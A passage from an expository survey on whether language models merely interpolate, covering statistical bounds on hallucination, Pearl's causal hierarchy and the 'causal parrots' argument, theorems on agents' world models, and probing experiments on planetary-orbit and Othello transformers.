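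Under the theory, if even the best setting of a model's weights misclassifies a share *opt* of the test items, the error rate is at least about 2 × *opt*. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with trigram models, an older kind that predicts each word from the two words before it. "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" end in the same two words, so a trigram model can't distinguish between them. One should continue with "her mind" and the other with "his mind", so the model must be wrong at least half the time. A model that uses the whole sentence avoids this problem. Because a better design can remove limits of this kind, they don't support the strong claim, which needs a limit that no redesign could remove.

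Kalai and colleagues also list errors that arise when a question differs from the training text. Their example is whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier, a question much like Chollet's about steel and feathers. They treat such errors as a familiar problem in statistics, where any method may fail on data unlike its sample.

### Controlled tests of the singleton rate

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the predicted relationship by building training sets with known singleton rates. They took facts about films from IMDb, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. They repeated the facts unevenly, so that a few could be very common and many rare, and drew 10,000 for each training set. They used these sets to train bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it.

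As the singleton rate rose from 0 to 100%, the share of false statements rose in a roughly straight line from about 0 to about 50%. It stayed below the singleton rate, which the theory permits because miscalibration also rose. The bigram models choose the year from the genre alone, so some of their errors probably came from a poor model and not from missing facts. Models that used more of the preceding text hallucinated less, but Miao and Kearns found the same relationship between the singleton rate and false statements in them.

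Miao and Kearns then deliberately miscalibrated the models. Giving extra weight to 312 examples, about 6% of the training set, halved the hallucination rate in some cases. They think this works because the model becomes overconfident about some true facts, states them more often, and generates fewer statements that it cannot distinguish as true or false.

Their other experiment used four small transformers and 10,000 invented biographies, each with a name, birth date, hometown, college, major, job title and employer. When the singleton rate was about 28%, repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in training cut the hallucination rate of one model, T5-Small, by roughly 40%, while its accuracy on direct questions held steady. In the two GPT-2 models, which are closer in design to today's chatbots, late repetition made hallucination worse. Repetition at the start of training reduced it, but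 only by 8–10%. The link between rare facts and false statements therefore looks more dependable than the benefit of repetition.

### When a model says something new

If miscalibration lowers the bound, a badly calibrated model might escape it altogether. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that miscalibration alone is not enough. They define a model's innovation rate as the probability it gives to statements that are absent from its training data. Suppose that at most K statements are true, that the model has not seen |U| of all possible statements, and that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. Then, for any small probability q above K/|U|,

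hallucination rate ≥ innovation rate × (1 − K/(q|U|))

with a probability of at least 1 − q. With 1,000 true statements, a million unseen ones and q = 0.01, the factor is 0.9. So, with 99% confidence, at least nine tenths of the model's new statements are false, however well or badly calibrated it is.

Das and Srivastava use another argument to get a bound with higher confidence. If a model spreads its new statements over many possibilities, most of them are false, because truths are rare. If it concentrates on a few, those are probably false too, because it had no basis for choosing them. The hallucination rate is therefore at least the innovation rate divided by K + 1, with a probability of at least 1 − K/|U|. In the same example, the confidence rises to 99.9%, but the minimum hallucination rate for a model that innovates 20% of the time falls to 0.02%.

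Das and Srivastava also derive a bound from the missing mass that does not weaken as the training set grows. Kalai and Vempala's bound did weaken unless they added a further assumption, so enough text alone might still have solved the problem. Das and Srivastava rule this out for any model that keeps innovating. But their missing-mass bound also divides by K + 1, so it guarantees very little when there are many facts.

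All of this assumes that unseen statements are equally likely to be true, which is not the case for derivable facts such as sums. Das and Srivastava tested a setting where the assumption fails. They trained simple word-sequence models on 2,350 customer reviews and asked people and chatbots whether the generated text could be a review. The share of rejected texts closely followed the innovation rate. But this test measured how often weak models write nonsense, so it doesn't show how often strong models state falsehoods.

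Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, point out that under Kalai and Vempala's assumptions an unseen statement has practically no chance of being true, so any learner can make almost no discoveries. They therefore add a frontier of plausible conjectures, each with a probability between α and β of being true given the training data. A model produces one falsehood for every discovery if its conjectures are true half the time, and nine if they are true one time in ten.

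Uzunoglu and colleagues prove that, for a well-calibrated model with plenty of data, the share of its output that is discoveries lies between about α(1 − ρ) × sr and β × sr, where sr is the singleton rate and ρ is the fraction of the model's new statements that fall outside the frontier. With a singleton rate of 20%, α = 0.1, β = 0.3 and ρ = 0.5, the share is between about 1% and 6%. To test this, they trained open models to propose chemical formulas and changes to DNA sequences, then counted exact matches with results published after the models' knowledge cutoff. Training sets with more singletons consistently produced more discoveries. The rare facts that make a model hallucinate can therefore also help it find something new, which is hard to reconcile with the part of the strong claim that rules out novelty.

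### The proof that hallucination is inevitable

A more sweeping result comes from Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*. They count a model as hallucinating if it fails to match the correct answer on even one possible input. Their proof uses diagonalisation, a method that Georg Cantor introduced in the nineteenth century to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. Put all language models, at every stage of their training, in a numbered list, and do the same with all questions. Then define the "truth" so that it differs from model 1's answer to question 1, from model 2's answer to question 2, and so on. Here it is always one more than the answer in bold:

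| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **4** | 7 | 1 |
| Model 2 | 4 | **2** | 9 |
| Model 3 | 5 | 7 | **0** |
| Truth | 5 | 3 | 1 |

Every model on the list is now wrong at least once. We can make each of them wrong infinitely often by choosing an answer to each question that differs from the answers of all the models up to that point in the list. For question 3, the answer must differ from those of models 1, 2 and 3, so the answer could be 2. Model 1 is then wrong on every question, model 2 on every question from the second onwards, and so on.

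The proof is valid, but it has little to do with interpolation, because it applies to every computer program, including a physics simulator that derives all its answers. It also defines the correct answers artificially, so that they contradict the models, and it does not show that the real answers to ordinary questions behave like this. Xu and colleagues do name some concrete tasks that real models fail, such as listing every string of n letters from a two-letter alphabet, but for n = 100 there are about 10³⁰ strings, too many for any machine to list. They also accept that a model that never answers does not hallucinate, and that their theorem does not apply to a model that can consult outside knowledge.

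Kalai and colleagues reply with the counterexample of a system that never hallucinates. It uses a database to answer a fixed set of questions, such as the chemical symbol for gold, and a calculator for well-formed sums such as 3 + 8, and it answers "I don't know" to everything else. The two results are compatible because Xu and colleagues require a correct answer to every question, while Kalai and colleagues allow abstention. Kalai and colleagues' own inequality implies that such a system must be badly calibrated, since it abstains on nearly everything that people write about. In OpenAI's summary of the work, they conclude that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no available answer, but that hallucination is still avoidable.

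Another reply, from Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, is that a model can fail on infinitely many inputs and still rarely fail, because an infinite set of inputs can have a tiny total probability. Suppose half of all questions are one word long, a quarter are two words long, an eighth are three, and so on. A model that fails on every question longer than 20 words fails on infinitely many, but only about one in a million questions that users ask would be that long. Suzuki and colleagues prove that enough good training data can make the probability of hallucination as small as one likes. But their theorem must hold even when the answers follow no pattern, so it needs enough data to cover nearly every question users are likely to ask, and such data may not exist for rare arbitrary facts.

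*Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (Imamura, 2026) shows that in formal mathematics, a program that never errs must sometimes abstain on questions that the axioms settle. The result concerns consistent systems of axioms strong enough for Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which implies that such systems leave some statements neither provable nor refutable. No program can say "yes" to every provable statement, "no" to every refutable one, and either answer or abstain on the rest. Its "yes" answers would give a computable way of separating the provable statements from the refutable ones, and logicians proved decades ago that there is none. This obstacle disappears for simpler systems, such as arithmetic with addition alone. Like the diagonal proof, the result applies to any machine, whether it interpolates or reasons.

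### Breadth and validity

A separate line of work studies what a learner can safely generate when it sees only valid examples. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) models a learner that is given a list of candidate languages, each a set of strings. The learner sees more and more strings from one of these languages, without being told which, and must produce new strings from the same language. Classical results show that it often cannot identify the language, but Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that it can still reach a point after which everything it produces is valid.

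It does this by becoming cautious. Suppose the strings are numbers, the examples so far are 8, 16 and 24, and the candidates are the even numbers, the multiples of 4 and the multiples of 8. Multiples of 8 belong to the language whichever candidate is right. But if the language is the even numbers, a learner that produces only multiples of 8 leaves out three quarters of it. When such a loss of variety is extreme, researchers call it mode collapse.

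Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, showed that for broad classes of languages, a learner that generalises beyond its examples must either produce some invalid strings or miss some valid ones. Later work quantifies this trade-off. *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) uses density, roughly the share of the language that the learner covers. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) allows the learner a fixed rate of errors, and proves that for every combination of error rate and density, there is a collection of languages that a learner can handle at those levels but not at stricter ones.

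Miao and Kearns's remedy has a similar drawback, since they warn that a model may keep returning to the facts its trainers repeated. But the theorems about generation in the limit assume that nobody tells the learner when it is wrong. Developers give models such feedback in post-training, and Das and Srivastava suggest that this feedback may reduce hallucination even in a model that continues to generate new statements.

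## What recorded data can reveal about causes

More text can supply a fact that a model lacks, such as someone's birthday, but it may not answer a question about causes, because observational data often fit several causal explanations. The computer scientist Judea Pearl bases his criticism of deep learning on this problem.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

Pearl sorts questions into three levels. Questions of association concern what one observation implies about another, such as what a doctor can infer about a disease from a symptom. Questions of intervention concern what would happen if somebody acted, such as whether taking an aspirin would cure a headache. Counterfactual questions concern what would have happened if the past had gone differently, such as whether a headache that went away after an aspirin would have gone away without it.

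*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) uses an invented disease to show how far the answers can differ. A quarter of the patients are naturally resistant to the disease. A drug saves every resistant patient who takes it, but everyone else who takes it dies. Without the drug, 70% of resistant patients and 30% of the others survive. Only resistant patients have high blood pressure, and doctors give the drug mainly to those who do.

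| Level | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Association | What share of patients who took the drug survived? | 74%, against 32% of those who did not take it |
| Intervention | What share would survive if everyone took it? | 25%, against 40% if nobody did |
| Counterfactual | Of the untreated patients who died, what share would the drug have saved? | About 2% |

The drug looks good in the hospital records because doctors gave it to patients it helps. A health official who relied on the records and gave it to everyone would reduce survival to 25%, lower than if nobody took it.

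Pearl objects that deep learning only fits curves. A network trained to predict the hospital records learns only associations, however closely it fits the data. Pearl (2018) lists seven tasks that he thinks such systems cannot do.

### Two causal structures behind the same data

Countries that eat more chocolate have more Nobel laureates per head. Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Parrots*, turn this well-known correlation into a simple model in which wealth explains both. Half of all countries are rich. A rich country has an even chance of eating a lot of chocolate and, separately, an even chance of having many laureates. Poor countries have neither. Among 800 countries, we would expect these numbers:

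| | Many laureates | Few laureates |
|---|---|---|
| High chocolate consumption | 100 | 100 |
| Low chocolate consumption | 100 | 500 |

Now suppose that wealth plays no part and chocolate itself produces laureates. A quarter of countries eat a lot of chocolate. Half of these have many laureates, and so do one sixth of the rest. The table is the same as before, with 100 and 100 in the top row and 100 and 500 in the bottom row.

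The two structures give different results only when somebody intervenes. If every country started eating a lot of chocolate, the number with many laureates would stay at 200 if wealth is the cause, but would rise to 400 if chocolate is. Data on more countries would make the four proportions more precise but would not show which structure is right. Recording each country's wealth would help only if we could assume that there was no other unrecorded cause.

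Bareinboim and colleagues' causal hierarchy theorem shows that, for almost every system of causes, complete knowledge of which things occur together leaves some questions about interventions open, and complete knowledge of the effects of interventions leaves some counterfactual questions open. "Almost every" means that a system picked at random would be an exception with probability zero. Ibeling and Icard (2021) reach a similar conclusion with different mathematics in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*. No amount of observational data or computing time can answer these questions about interventions without either an experiment or an assumption about the causes. With a partial diagram of what influences what, statisticians can often calculate the effect of an action from observational data.

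The theorem limits what anyone can learn from the data alone. A physicist who had only the four numbers about chocolate could not tell the structures apart, so the theorem does not distinguish systems that interpolate from systems that derive. It also has little to do with hallucinations such as invented birthdays, because asking for a birthday does not involve an intervention.

### The causal parrots argument

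Zečević and colleagues wanted to test Pearl's remark on social media that models such as GPT-3 are "castles in the air". The causal hierarchy theorem seems to support him, since it implies that larger models and more observations will never be enough. But Zečević and colleagues point out that the theorem assumes the learner has no information about causes, and the text that language models train on is full of such information.

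In their example, a person can learn that altitude affects temperature by measuring both in many places and analysing the figures, with some assumptions about the form of the relationship, or by reading it on Wikipedia. Similarly, a sentence such as "wealth explains both chocolate consumption and Nobel prizes" is part of the observed text, but it describes what would happen under an intervention. Someone who has read it, and who knows that a quarter of countries have many laureates, can conclude that changing chocolate consumption would leave that share unchanged.

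Zečević and colleagues conjecture that language models answer causal questions correctly only because the facts appeared in their training data and repeating them minimised the training error. Such a model would be a "causal parrot", repeating correlations between causal questions and their answers. It would also repeat false statements, which would explain why models answer only some causal questions correctly.

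The loophole is real, but the conjecture is hard to test. Zečević and colleagues list three things that a proof would need, and call two of them "arguably infeasible or at least fiendishly difficult to validate": identifying the source of the causal facts in the training data, and showing that those facts were the best answers for reducing the training error. The conjecture also shares a weakness with the idea of interpolation on a learned surface. If the "facts" in the data include general rules, such as "if A causes B and B causes C, then A causes C", a model could derive new answers from them and still count as a parrot.

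One of their own results is some evidence for this. Given worked examples, GPT-4 correctly answered every question about causal chains between made-up things such as "Quab" and "Blaong". They object that a model may just be copying the reasoning in the examples. That is possible, but no text could have supplied those answers, so the model must at least have applied a pattern of inference to new terms. The chocolate example also requires an inference, because the sentence about wealth does not contain the answer "a quarter".

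### Learning from reports of experiments

Text also records what happened when people intervened, so a model that learns passively from text can still receive data from interventions. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) argues that experimental results in a scientific paper are still interventional data for someone who only reads the paper. If researchers had randomly assigned countries to eat more chocolate and reported that the share with many laureates stayed at a quarter, the report would also settle for its readers whether eating more chocolate produces more laureates.

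Lampinen and colleagues asked whether a learner could learn how to experiment from recorded data. They built systems of five variables, A to E, and changed the causal links between them in each episode. An expert program set each variable in turn to find what it affected and then, given a variable to maximise, took the best action. They trained a transformer-based agent only to imitate recordings of this expert. In all the recordings, D had no effect on E, either directly or through other variables.

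They then tested the agent on systems in which D was the main influence on E. The agent ran its own experiments, used this link even though it had been absent from training, and earned nearly the highest possible reward. Its actions matched the best strategy more closely than simpler rules, such as following correlations or repeating the earlier action that had given the highest value. In another version, only five of ten variables mattered, and the agent learned to experiment on just those five, even in combinations missing from its training data.

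They also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters that had been trained only to predict text. In a text-based game, objects differed in colour, shape and texture, and one of these properties secretly determined the reward. The model could change an object to see whether a property mattered. The prompt contained four example games in which the reward always depended on one of the same two properties. When the reward in a new game depended on the third, the model could still identify it, but only if the examples included explanations or written reasoning.

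These results do not contradict the causal hierarchy theorem, because the agents obtained new interventional data during the test. Observation alone was not enough when Lampinen and colleagues tested it. The agent had learned from the recordings how to find causes, but it still needed to carry out the experiments. A chatbot answering from its weights alone cannot do this, though an agent that can run code or operate laboratory equipment can. The systems in the study were small, with no feedback loops and few possible experiments, and Lampinen and colleagues expect active learning to work better than passive learning in general.

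A model that has read about two trials of the drug for the invented disease might wrongly recommend withdrawing it. In the trial where everyone took the drug, 25% survived, and in the trial where nobody took it, 40% did. But 44% of patients survive under the doctors' existing practice, so more would die if the drug were withdrawn. A further trial that reported separately on patients with high blood pressure would reveal the mistake, since all of them survive with the drug and only 70% without it. Someone who understood how resistance, blood pressure and the drug were related could work this out without another trial. A model that can only repeat reported results can give the effects of interventions people have tried. To predict the effect of a new one, it needs the mechanism, or a good reason to think that the new case resembles an old one.

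### Theorems about what capable agents must have learned

Other theorems concern what an agent must have learned in order to perform well. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, prove that an agent must have learned a causal model of its environment if it makes good decisions under a large enough range of changes to that environment. They measure performance by regret, which is how much worse an agent does on average than the best possible agent.

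Suppose an agent bets on whether a country has many Nobel laureates. A correct bet on "many" pays 2 and a correct bet on "few" pays 1, so "many" is the better bet when its probability is above one third. The agent then learns that somebody has forced the country to eat a lot of chocolate. The probability of many laureates is now 25% if wealth is the real cause, so the agent should bet on "few", but 50% if chocolate is the cause, so it should bet on "many". An agent that bets correctly in such cases must contain information about which causal structure is right. Richens and Everitt recover the whole causal model by mixing interventions in different proportions and noting where the agent changes its bet. If the agent's expected payoff is slightly below the best possible, they recover an approximate model that may leave out weak causal links.

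They assume that the agent's decision does not affect the environment, just as a bet does not affect who wins a Nobel prize, but they think the result would hold without this assumption. A more demanding condition is that the agent must cope with every local change to every relevant variable, including variables it can't observe, although it may be told what has changed. The theorem does not show that training will produce such an agent. If the training data fit two causal structures equally well, no agent can learn from the data which one is right, so none can be robust to all these changes. The result is therefore compatible with the causal hierarchy theorem.

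Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a related result about agents that pursue many different goals in an unchanging environment. Here a world model is a list of probabilities for what follows each action in each situation. Imagine a robot whose grip sometimes fails. Before it makes 100 attempts, it must choose between aiming for at most k successes and aiming for more than k. A competent robot chooses whichever is more likely. If it switches from one to the other when k is about 70, its choices imply that the grip works about 70% of the time. For any such probability P, the error in the value recovered from the agent's choices is at most

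√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

where n is the largest number of successive subgoals the agent can handle, and δ is its greatest failure rate relative to the best possible agent. With P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the limit is about 0.24 for 11 subgoals, 0.07 for 101 and 0.02 for 1,001. So an agent that succeeds at long tasks must have an accurate world model. An agent that pursues only immediate outcomes needs none, and Richens and colleagues prove that its choices reveal nothing definite about these probabilities.

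This theorem assumes a finite environment with fixed rules, which the agent can observe in full and in which it can get from any situation to any other. It guarantees less causal knowledge than Richens and Everitt's result, because the recovered model predicts what follows an action but may not show whether one of two simultaneous conditions causes the other. Adapting to a changed environment therefore takes more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same one.

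*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and see only part of their environment, as long as δ is below one half. But the goals refer to the true state of the environment, so an agent may reach one without being able to tell that it has. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, an agent that observed nothing useful could perform perfectly while knowing nothing about the world. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires good performance only on average over a set of tests. This is enough to recover the effects of actions but not counterfactuals, and an agent need not learn any distinction that the tests never require.

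None of these theorems shows that a particular language model has a world model. To apply them, someone would first have to show that the model performs nearly as well as possible under all the required changes, or on long sequences of goals. A high score on familiar questions is not enough, as Vafa and colleagues found with their orbit forecaster. The theorems' assumptions also fit chatbots poorly, because the world that chatbots answer questions about is not a finite set of situations they can observe. A model's mistakes do not prove that it lacks a world model, since an agent can have a good one and plan badly with it. Even when the conditions hold, Richens and colleagues prove only that the agent's behaviour encodes a world model, not that the agent uses one to plan.

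### Does reliability require derivation?

Many critics assume that a system cannot be reliable about facts unless it can derive them from their causes. Alvin Goldman's *A Causal Theory of Knowing* (1967) addresses a similar question about human knowledge. Goldman proposes that a person knows an empirical fact only if the fact is causally connected to the belief in an appropriate way. In one example, someone sees solidified lava and infers that a volcano once erupted there. The person knows this if the lava came from the eruption. If someone had removed that lava and someone else had later put down other lava, the belief would still be true but would not be knowledge.

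Under Goldman's theory, the fact can cause the belief, or the two can share a common cause, which allows for knowledge of the future. The believer doesn't always have to work out the fact from its causes. People know their birthdays because their parents told them and a certificate confirms it, not because they calculated the date from the biology of pregnancy. The birth caused the parents' memories and the certificate, and for a famous person the causal chain continues through reference works and web pages into a language model's weights. If a model can have beliefs, a date stored this way could count as knowledge under Goldman's theory. A lucky guess at Adam Kalai's birthday could not, because his date of birth has no causal connection to the guess. Sums fall outside the theory, which Goldman limited to empirical facts.

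Goldman later defended reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if the process that produced it usually produces true beliefs. A model that states only the birthdays it has stored is reliable in this sense without deriving anything. But critics of reliabilism ask how we should decide which process to assess. A model that learned every date in the earlier training set, which had a singleton rate of 20%, and guessed the rest would be right on about 80% of all birthday questions. It would be right nearly always about celebrities and almost never about people missing from the data. A user who can't tell which kind of answer they have received gains little from the model's accuracy about celebrities. The model could solve this problem by abstaining when it hasn't learned a date, but not by trying to derive one.

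Most of what people know about the past and distant places comes from testimony. David Hume thought we need evidence of a witness's reliability before we believe them, while Thomas Reid thought we may trust people unless we have a reason not to. Both accept that we can learn a fact from someone who did not derive it. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey goes further and describes a schoolteacher who rejects evolution but teaches it accurately, so that the pupils gain knowledge the teacher lacks. By that standard, a language model could reliably pass on birthdays without understanding births. But testimony requires that someone had access to the fact. Nobody can testify to the survival rate under a treatment policy that no one has tried, so a model asked about it has to work out the answer or help to run the trial.

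## Experiments with planetary orbits and board games

The theorems about capable agents do not settle whether training on sequences produces a world model in practice. Researchers can test this in a simulated world whose law they chose, because they can check separately whether a model predicts well and whether it has learned the law. They also generate all the training data, so the model cannot repeat the law from a physics textbook or rulebook. Every fact in such a world is derivable, so these experiments test whether a network can learn to compute a rule by fitting examples.

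### Accurate orbits and nonsensical forces

For *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems under Newton's laws, each with a star and up to ten planets. They recorded the positions at regular intervals and converted each coordinate into one of 7,000 tokens. Each token covers a strip of space about 0.014 astronomical units (AU) wide, where 1 AU is the Earth's distance from the sun. They then trained a transformer with 109 million weights on the resulting 20 billion tokens to predict the next position.

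The transformer predicted orbits extremely well in solar systems that were not in its training data. Its R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average, was above 0.9999. Guessing that a planet stays where it is would also score above 0.99, because planets move little between observations. But the transformer's squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from that guess, and still about 1,000 times smaller when predicting 100 steps ahead.

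Vafa and colleagues then trained the same network further, or fine-tuned it, to output the gravitational force on a planet. Newton's law makes this force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. For orbits from our own solar system, they supplied the true force at 1% of the points, and the network filled in the rest poorly. They also fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems. To see what law its answers implied, they used symbolic regression, which searches for the formula that best matches a set of numbers. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, including

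F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) and F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁)

None of the five was Newton's law, and the force in the first of these does not depend on distance at all.

For comparison, they gave a much simpler program the true masses, relative positions and velocities. It answered each question only by interpolating between the two most similar training cases, and symbolic regression on its answers recovered Newton's law in all five samples. It succeeded because it was interpolating between the right quantities. This suggests that the transformer's problem was how it represented the orbits, rather than interpolation itself.

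### The inductive bias probe

Vafa and colleagues also devised a more general test, the inductive bias probe. A learner with only a few examples has to fill in the remaining cases somehow, and its tendency to do so in one way and not another is its inductive bias. If a model has learned the states of a world, it should fill in the remaining cases according to those states. In the board game Othello, a state is an arrangement of discs on the board, and the test works like this:

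1. Assign each board a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Fine-tune the model on 100 examples, each a sequence of moves with the label of the board it leads to.
3. Record the labels that the model predicts for other sequences.
4. Repeat with new random labels, for 100 rounds in all.

One part of the score measures how consistently the model gives the same prediction for two sequences that lead to the same board, and the other measures how well it distinguishes sequences that lead to different boards. On each part, 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. Both parts are needed because a model that always predicted 0 would score 1 for consistency but 0 for distinguishing boards.

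A transformer trained on Othello, whose top predicted move was legal 99.9% of the time, scored 0.70 for consistency and 0.62 for distinguishing boards. An untrained transformer scored 0.71 and 0.84, so by this measure training on Othello had not helped. But after both were fine-tuned to predict which player had more discs, the Othello-trained transformer was right 96% of the time and the other 75%. The Othello-trained transformer must have contained useful information about the board, even though the probe found no strong tendency to rely on it.

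The states of a solar system vary continuously, so for orbits the researchers replaced the random labels with simple functions of the masses, relative positions and velocities. The orbit model often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for very similar ones.

### Linear probes and the missing map

Liu and colleagues used linear probes, among other methods, to investigate why the orbit model failed. At each layer, the model represents its input as a list of 768 numbers. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. Researchers choose the weights so that the total comes as close as possible to a known quantity, such as a planet's distance from the sun, and they leave the model unchanged. They usually then test the probe on new cases. A weighted sum can do very little computation, so if the probe predicts the quantity well, the model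 has probably done most of the computation.

The orbit model begins training with a random list of 768 numbers for each coordinate token. Nothing indicates that token 3,500 is next to token 3,501, so the model has to learn the layout of space from data. When Liu and colleagues used linear probes to read each token's position from its numbers, they got an R² of only about 0.86. For coordinates spread evenly between −50 and 50 AU, this implies a typical error of about 11 AU, more than Saturn's distance from the sun. They argue that a model with such a poor map can't reliably calculate distances, and so can't calculate gravity. They accept that the model might store a better map in a form that linear probes miss. Its accurate predictions suggest that it had precise positions in some form.

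They then gave transformers the coordinates as ordinary numbers. At first, small errors built up until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the input positions during training largely fixed this, because the model learned to predict from slightly wrong inputs. With a suitable amount of noise, these transformers predicted orbits better than ones that used tokens.

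### Kepler's method and Newton's

Even with a good map, the transformer did not compute forces precisely until Liu and colleagues limited how many past positions it could use. They trained one version that used only the last 2 positions and another that used up to 100. The table gives the R² of linear probes for the force and for the size and shape of the orbit's ellipse:

| | 2 past positions | 100 past positions |
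|---|---|---|
| Gravitational force | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| Ellipse | about 0.9 | 0.998 |
| Long predictions | Less accurate | More accurate |

An R² of 0.9 leaves a typical error of about 32% of the quantity's standard deviation, while an R² of 0.999 leaves about 3%. The transformer represented the force, as Newton's method requires, when it could use two positions, and the ellipse, as Kepler's method does, when it could use 100. Both versions had the same basic design, so the amount of history they could use determined which method they learned.

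The probe recovered the force's overall strength as well as its horizontal and vertical components. Recovering the components alone would not show that the network used the force. In Newton's method, acceleration is proportional to next − 2 × now + previous, which is a weighted sum of three positions, so a linear probe could read the components from any network that held all three positions precisely. The overall strength is not a weighted sum of positions, so this objection does not apply to it.

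The ellipse-fitting model predicted long orbits more accurately. Liu and colleagues explain that it is less sensitive to noise because it uses many positions at once, while the Newtonian model uses only the last two and carries any error forward. Curve fitting can therefore predict better than the causal model in familiar conditions, and training that rewards only accurate predictions does not favor Newton's method there. Newton's method should do better in unfamiliar conditions, such as when a second heavy body is nearby. Liu and colleagues expect this too, but they present it as speculation.

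### Did fine-tuning erase the physics?

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, argue that the original test damaged what it was supposed to measure. They repeated the orbit experiment and applied a linear probe to one of the network's deep layers without changing the network. On 50 sets of orbits unlike the training data, the probe's force estimates had a correlation of 0.91 with the true forces, compared with 0.45 for a linear probe on the raw coordinates. When they fine-tuned the whole network to output forces, as Vafa and colleagues had done, the correlation was only 0.05. The fine-tuning data included only one stellar mass, and the network represented speed and distance less clearly afterwards.

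This is good evidence that the network contained more physics than its fine-tuned answers suggested. But a correlation of 0.91 corresponds to an R² of at most 0.83, far below the 0.999 that Liu and colleagues achieved. A linear probe also shows only whether information about force is present, while fine-tuning shows whether the network will use it on a new task. A physicist applying the model to a new problem would need it to contain the information and use it.

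Fine-tuning can also make a model look better than it is. In a supernova simulation, the networks predicted poorly, and linear probes recovered almost no information about energy from them (correlations of 0.2 or less). Full fine-tuning raised the correlation to 0.71, but Internò and colleagues attribute this to the network learning the task from scratch.

More recently, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) found in *Where Structure Enters a World Model* that a transformer of similar size still had trouble predicting forces. They fine-tuned it on 25 force measurements per orbit and scored the direction of each predicted force, with 1 for the correct direction and 0 for a direction at right angles to it. The average score was 0.34. It rose to 0.54 when they gave positions relative to the star and also trained the network to predict how its own internal representation of a planet would change,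 although this result comes from a single training run.

Christou and colleagues also found that a model can predict positions more accurately while following the laws of physics less closely. A planet's angular momentum, which depends on its mass, speed and distance from the star, stays constant along its orbit. Of the main versions they compared, the one that predicted positions best showed more drift in angular momentum than several less accurate ones.

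### Reading the board in Othello

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. The legal moves depend on the current colours, but a written record of the game lists only the square chosen on each turn, so a reader has to track every colour change to work out the colours.

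Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer on the records of 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves, without telling it the rules or that there was a board. In new games, the move it rated most likely was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To check that it had not memorised games, they trained another copy without any games that opened on C5, one of the four possible first moves. This removed a quarter of all possible games, but the copy still chose illegal moves only 0.02% of the time on games it had never seen.

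Li and colleagues then tested whether they could read the state of the board from the network's internal activations. A probe consisting of a small neural network misjudged as few as 1.7% of the squares, compared with about 26% for the same kind of probe on an untrained transformer. Linear probes misjudged more than 20%, so the researchers concluded that the network did not store the board in a simple linear form.

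*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that the network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. A linear probe for this was right on up to 99.6% of squares. The earlier linear probes had tested for black and white instead. A disc is black if it belongs to the player about to move on black's turn, or to the opponent on white's turn. No weighted sum of ownership and turn can tell whether a disc is black or white, so a linear probe for this fails even though the network has the information.

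A probe can succeed even if the network doesn't use the information the probe reads, so both teams changed the network's internal activity to represent a different board and checked whether its moves changed to match. When Nanda and colleagues switched the ownership of one disc, the network's predictions averaged 0.10 errors under the rules for the altered board, compared with 2.72 without the change. They note that in the earlier study this worked even for boards that no legal game could produce. Such boards cannot have appeared in the training data, so the network's moves are hard to explain as a blend of remembered games.

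In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) rechecked the probes against a stricter baseline. A program that records who played on each square but ignores all flips can classify about 80% of squares correctly. A linear probe for black and white reached only 74.5%, so its accuracy was not evidence that the network tracks flips. A linear probe for ownership reached 98.6%, which closes 92% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score.

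### Enough of the board to play

Vafa and colleagues found that this world model was incomplete. When they fine-tuned Othello models to output the whole board, the models made many errors, but the incorrect boards often allowed exactly the same next moves as the correct ones. The models had recovered enough of the board to list the legal moves. The inductive bias probe supported this, since the transformer scored 0.46 for distinguishing boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 for distinguishing boards with different ones.

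Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, explain how this fits with the successful probes. They found that a transformer better represents the squares that affect the next legal moves, but that linear probes can still recover the others better than chance. Training directly encourages the network to represent squares that affect the next move. Other squares may matter several moves later, and the network can reuse its earlier work for those later predictions. It also applies the same weights at every point in the game, so a calculation it learned for positions when a square matters also runs even when it doesn't.

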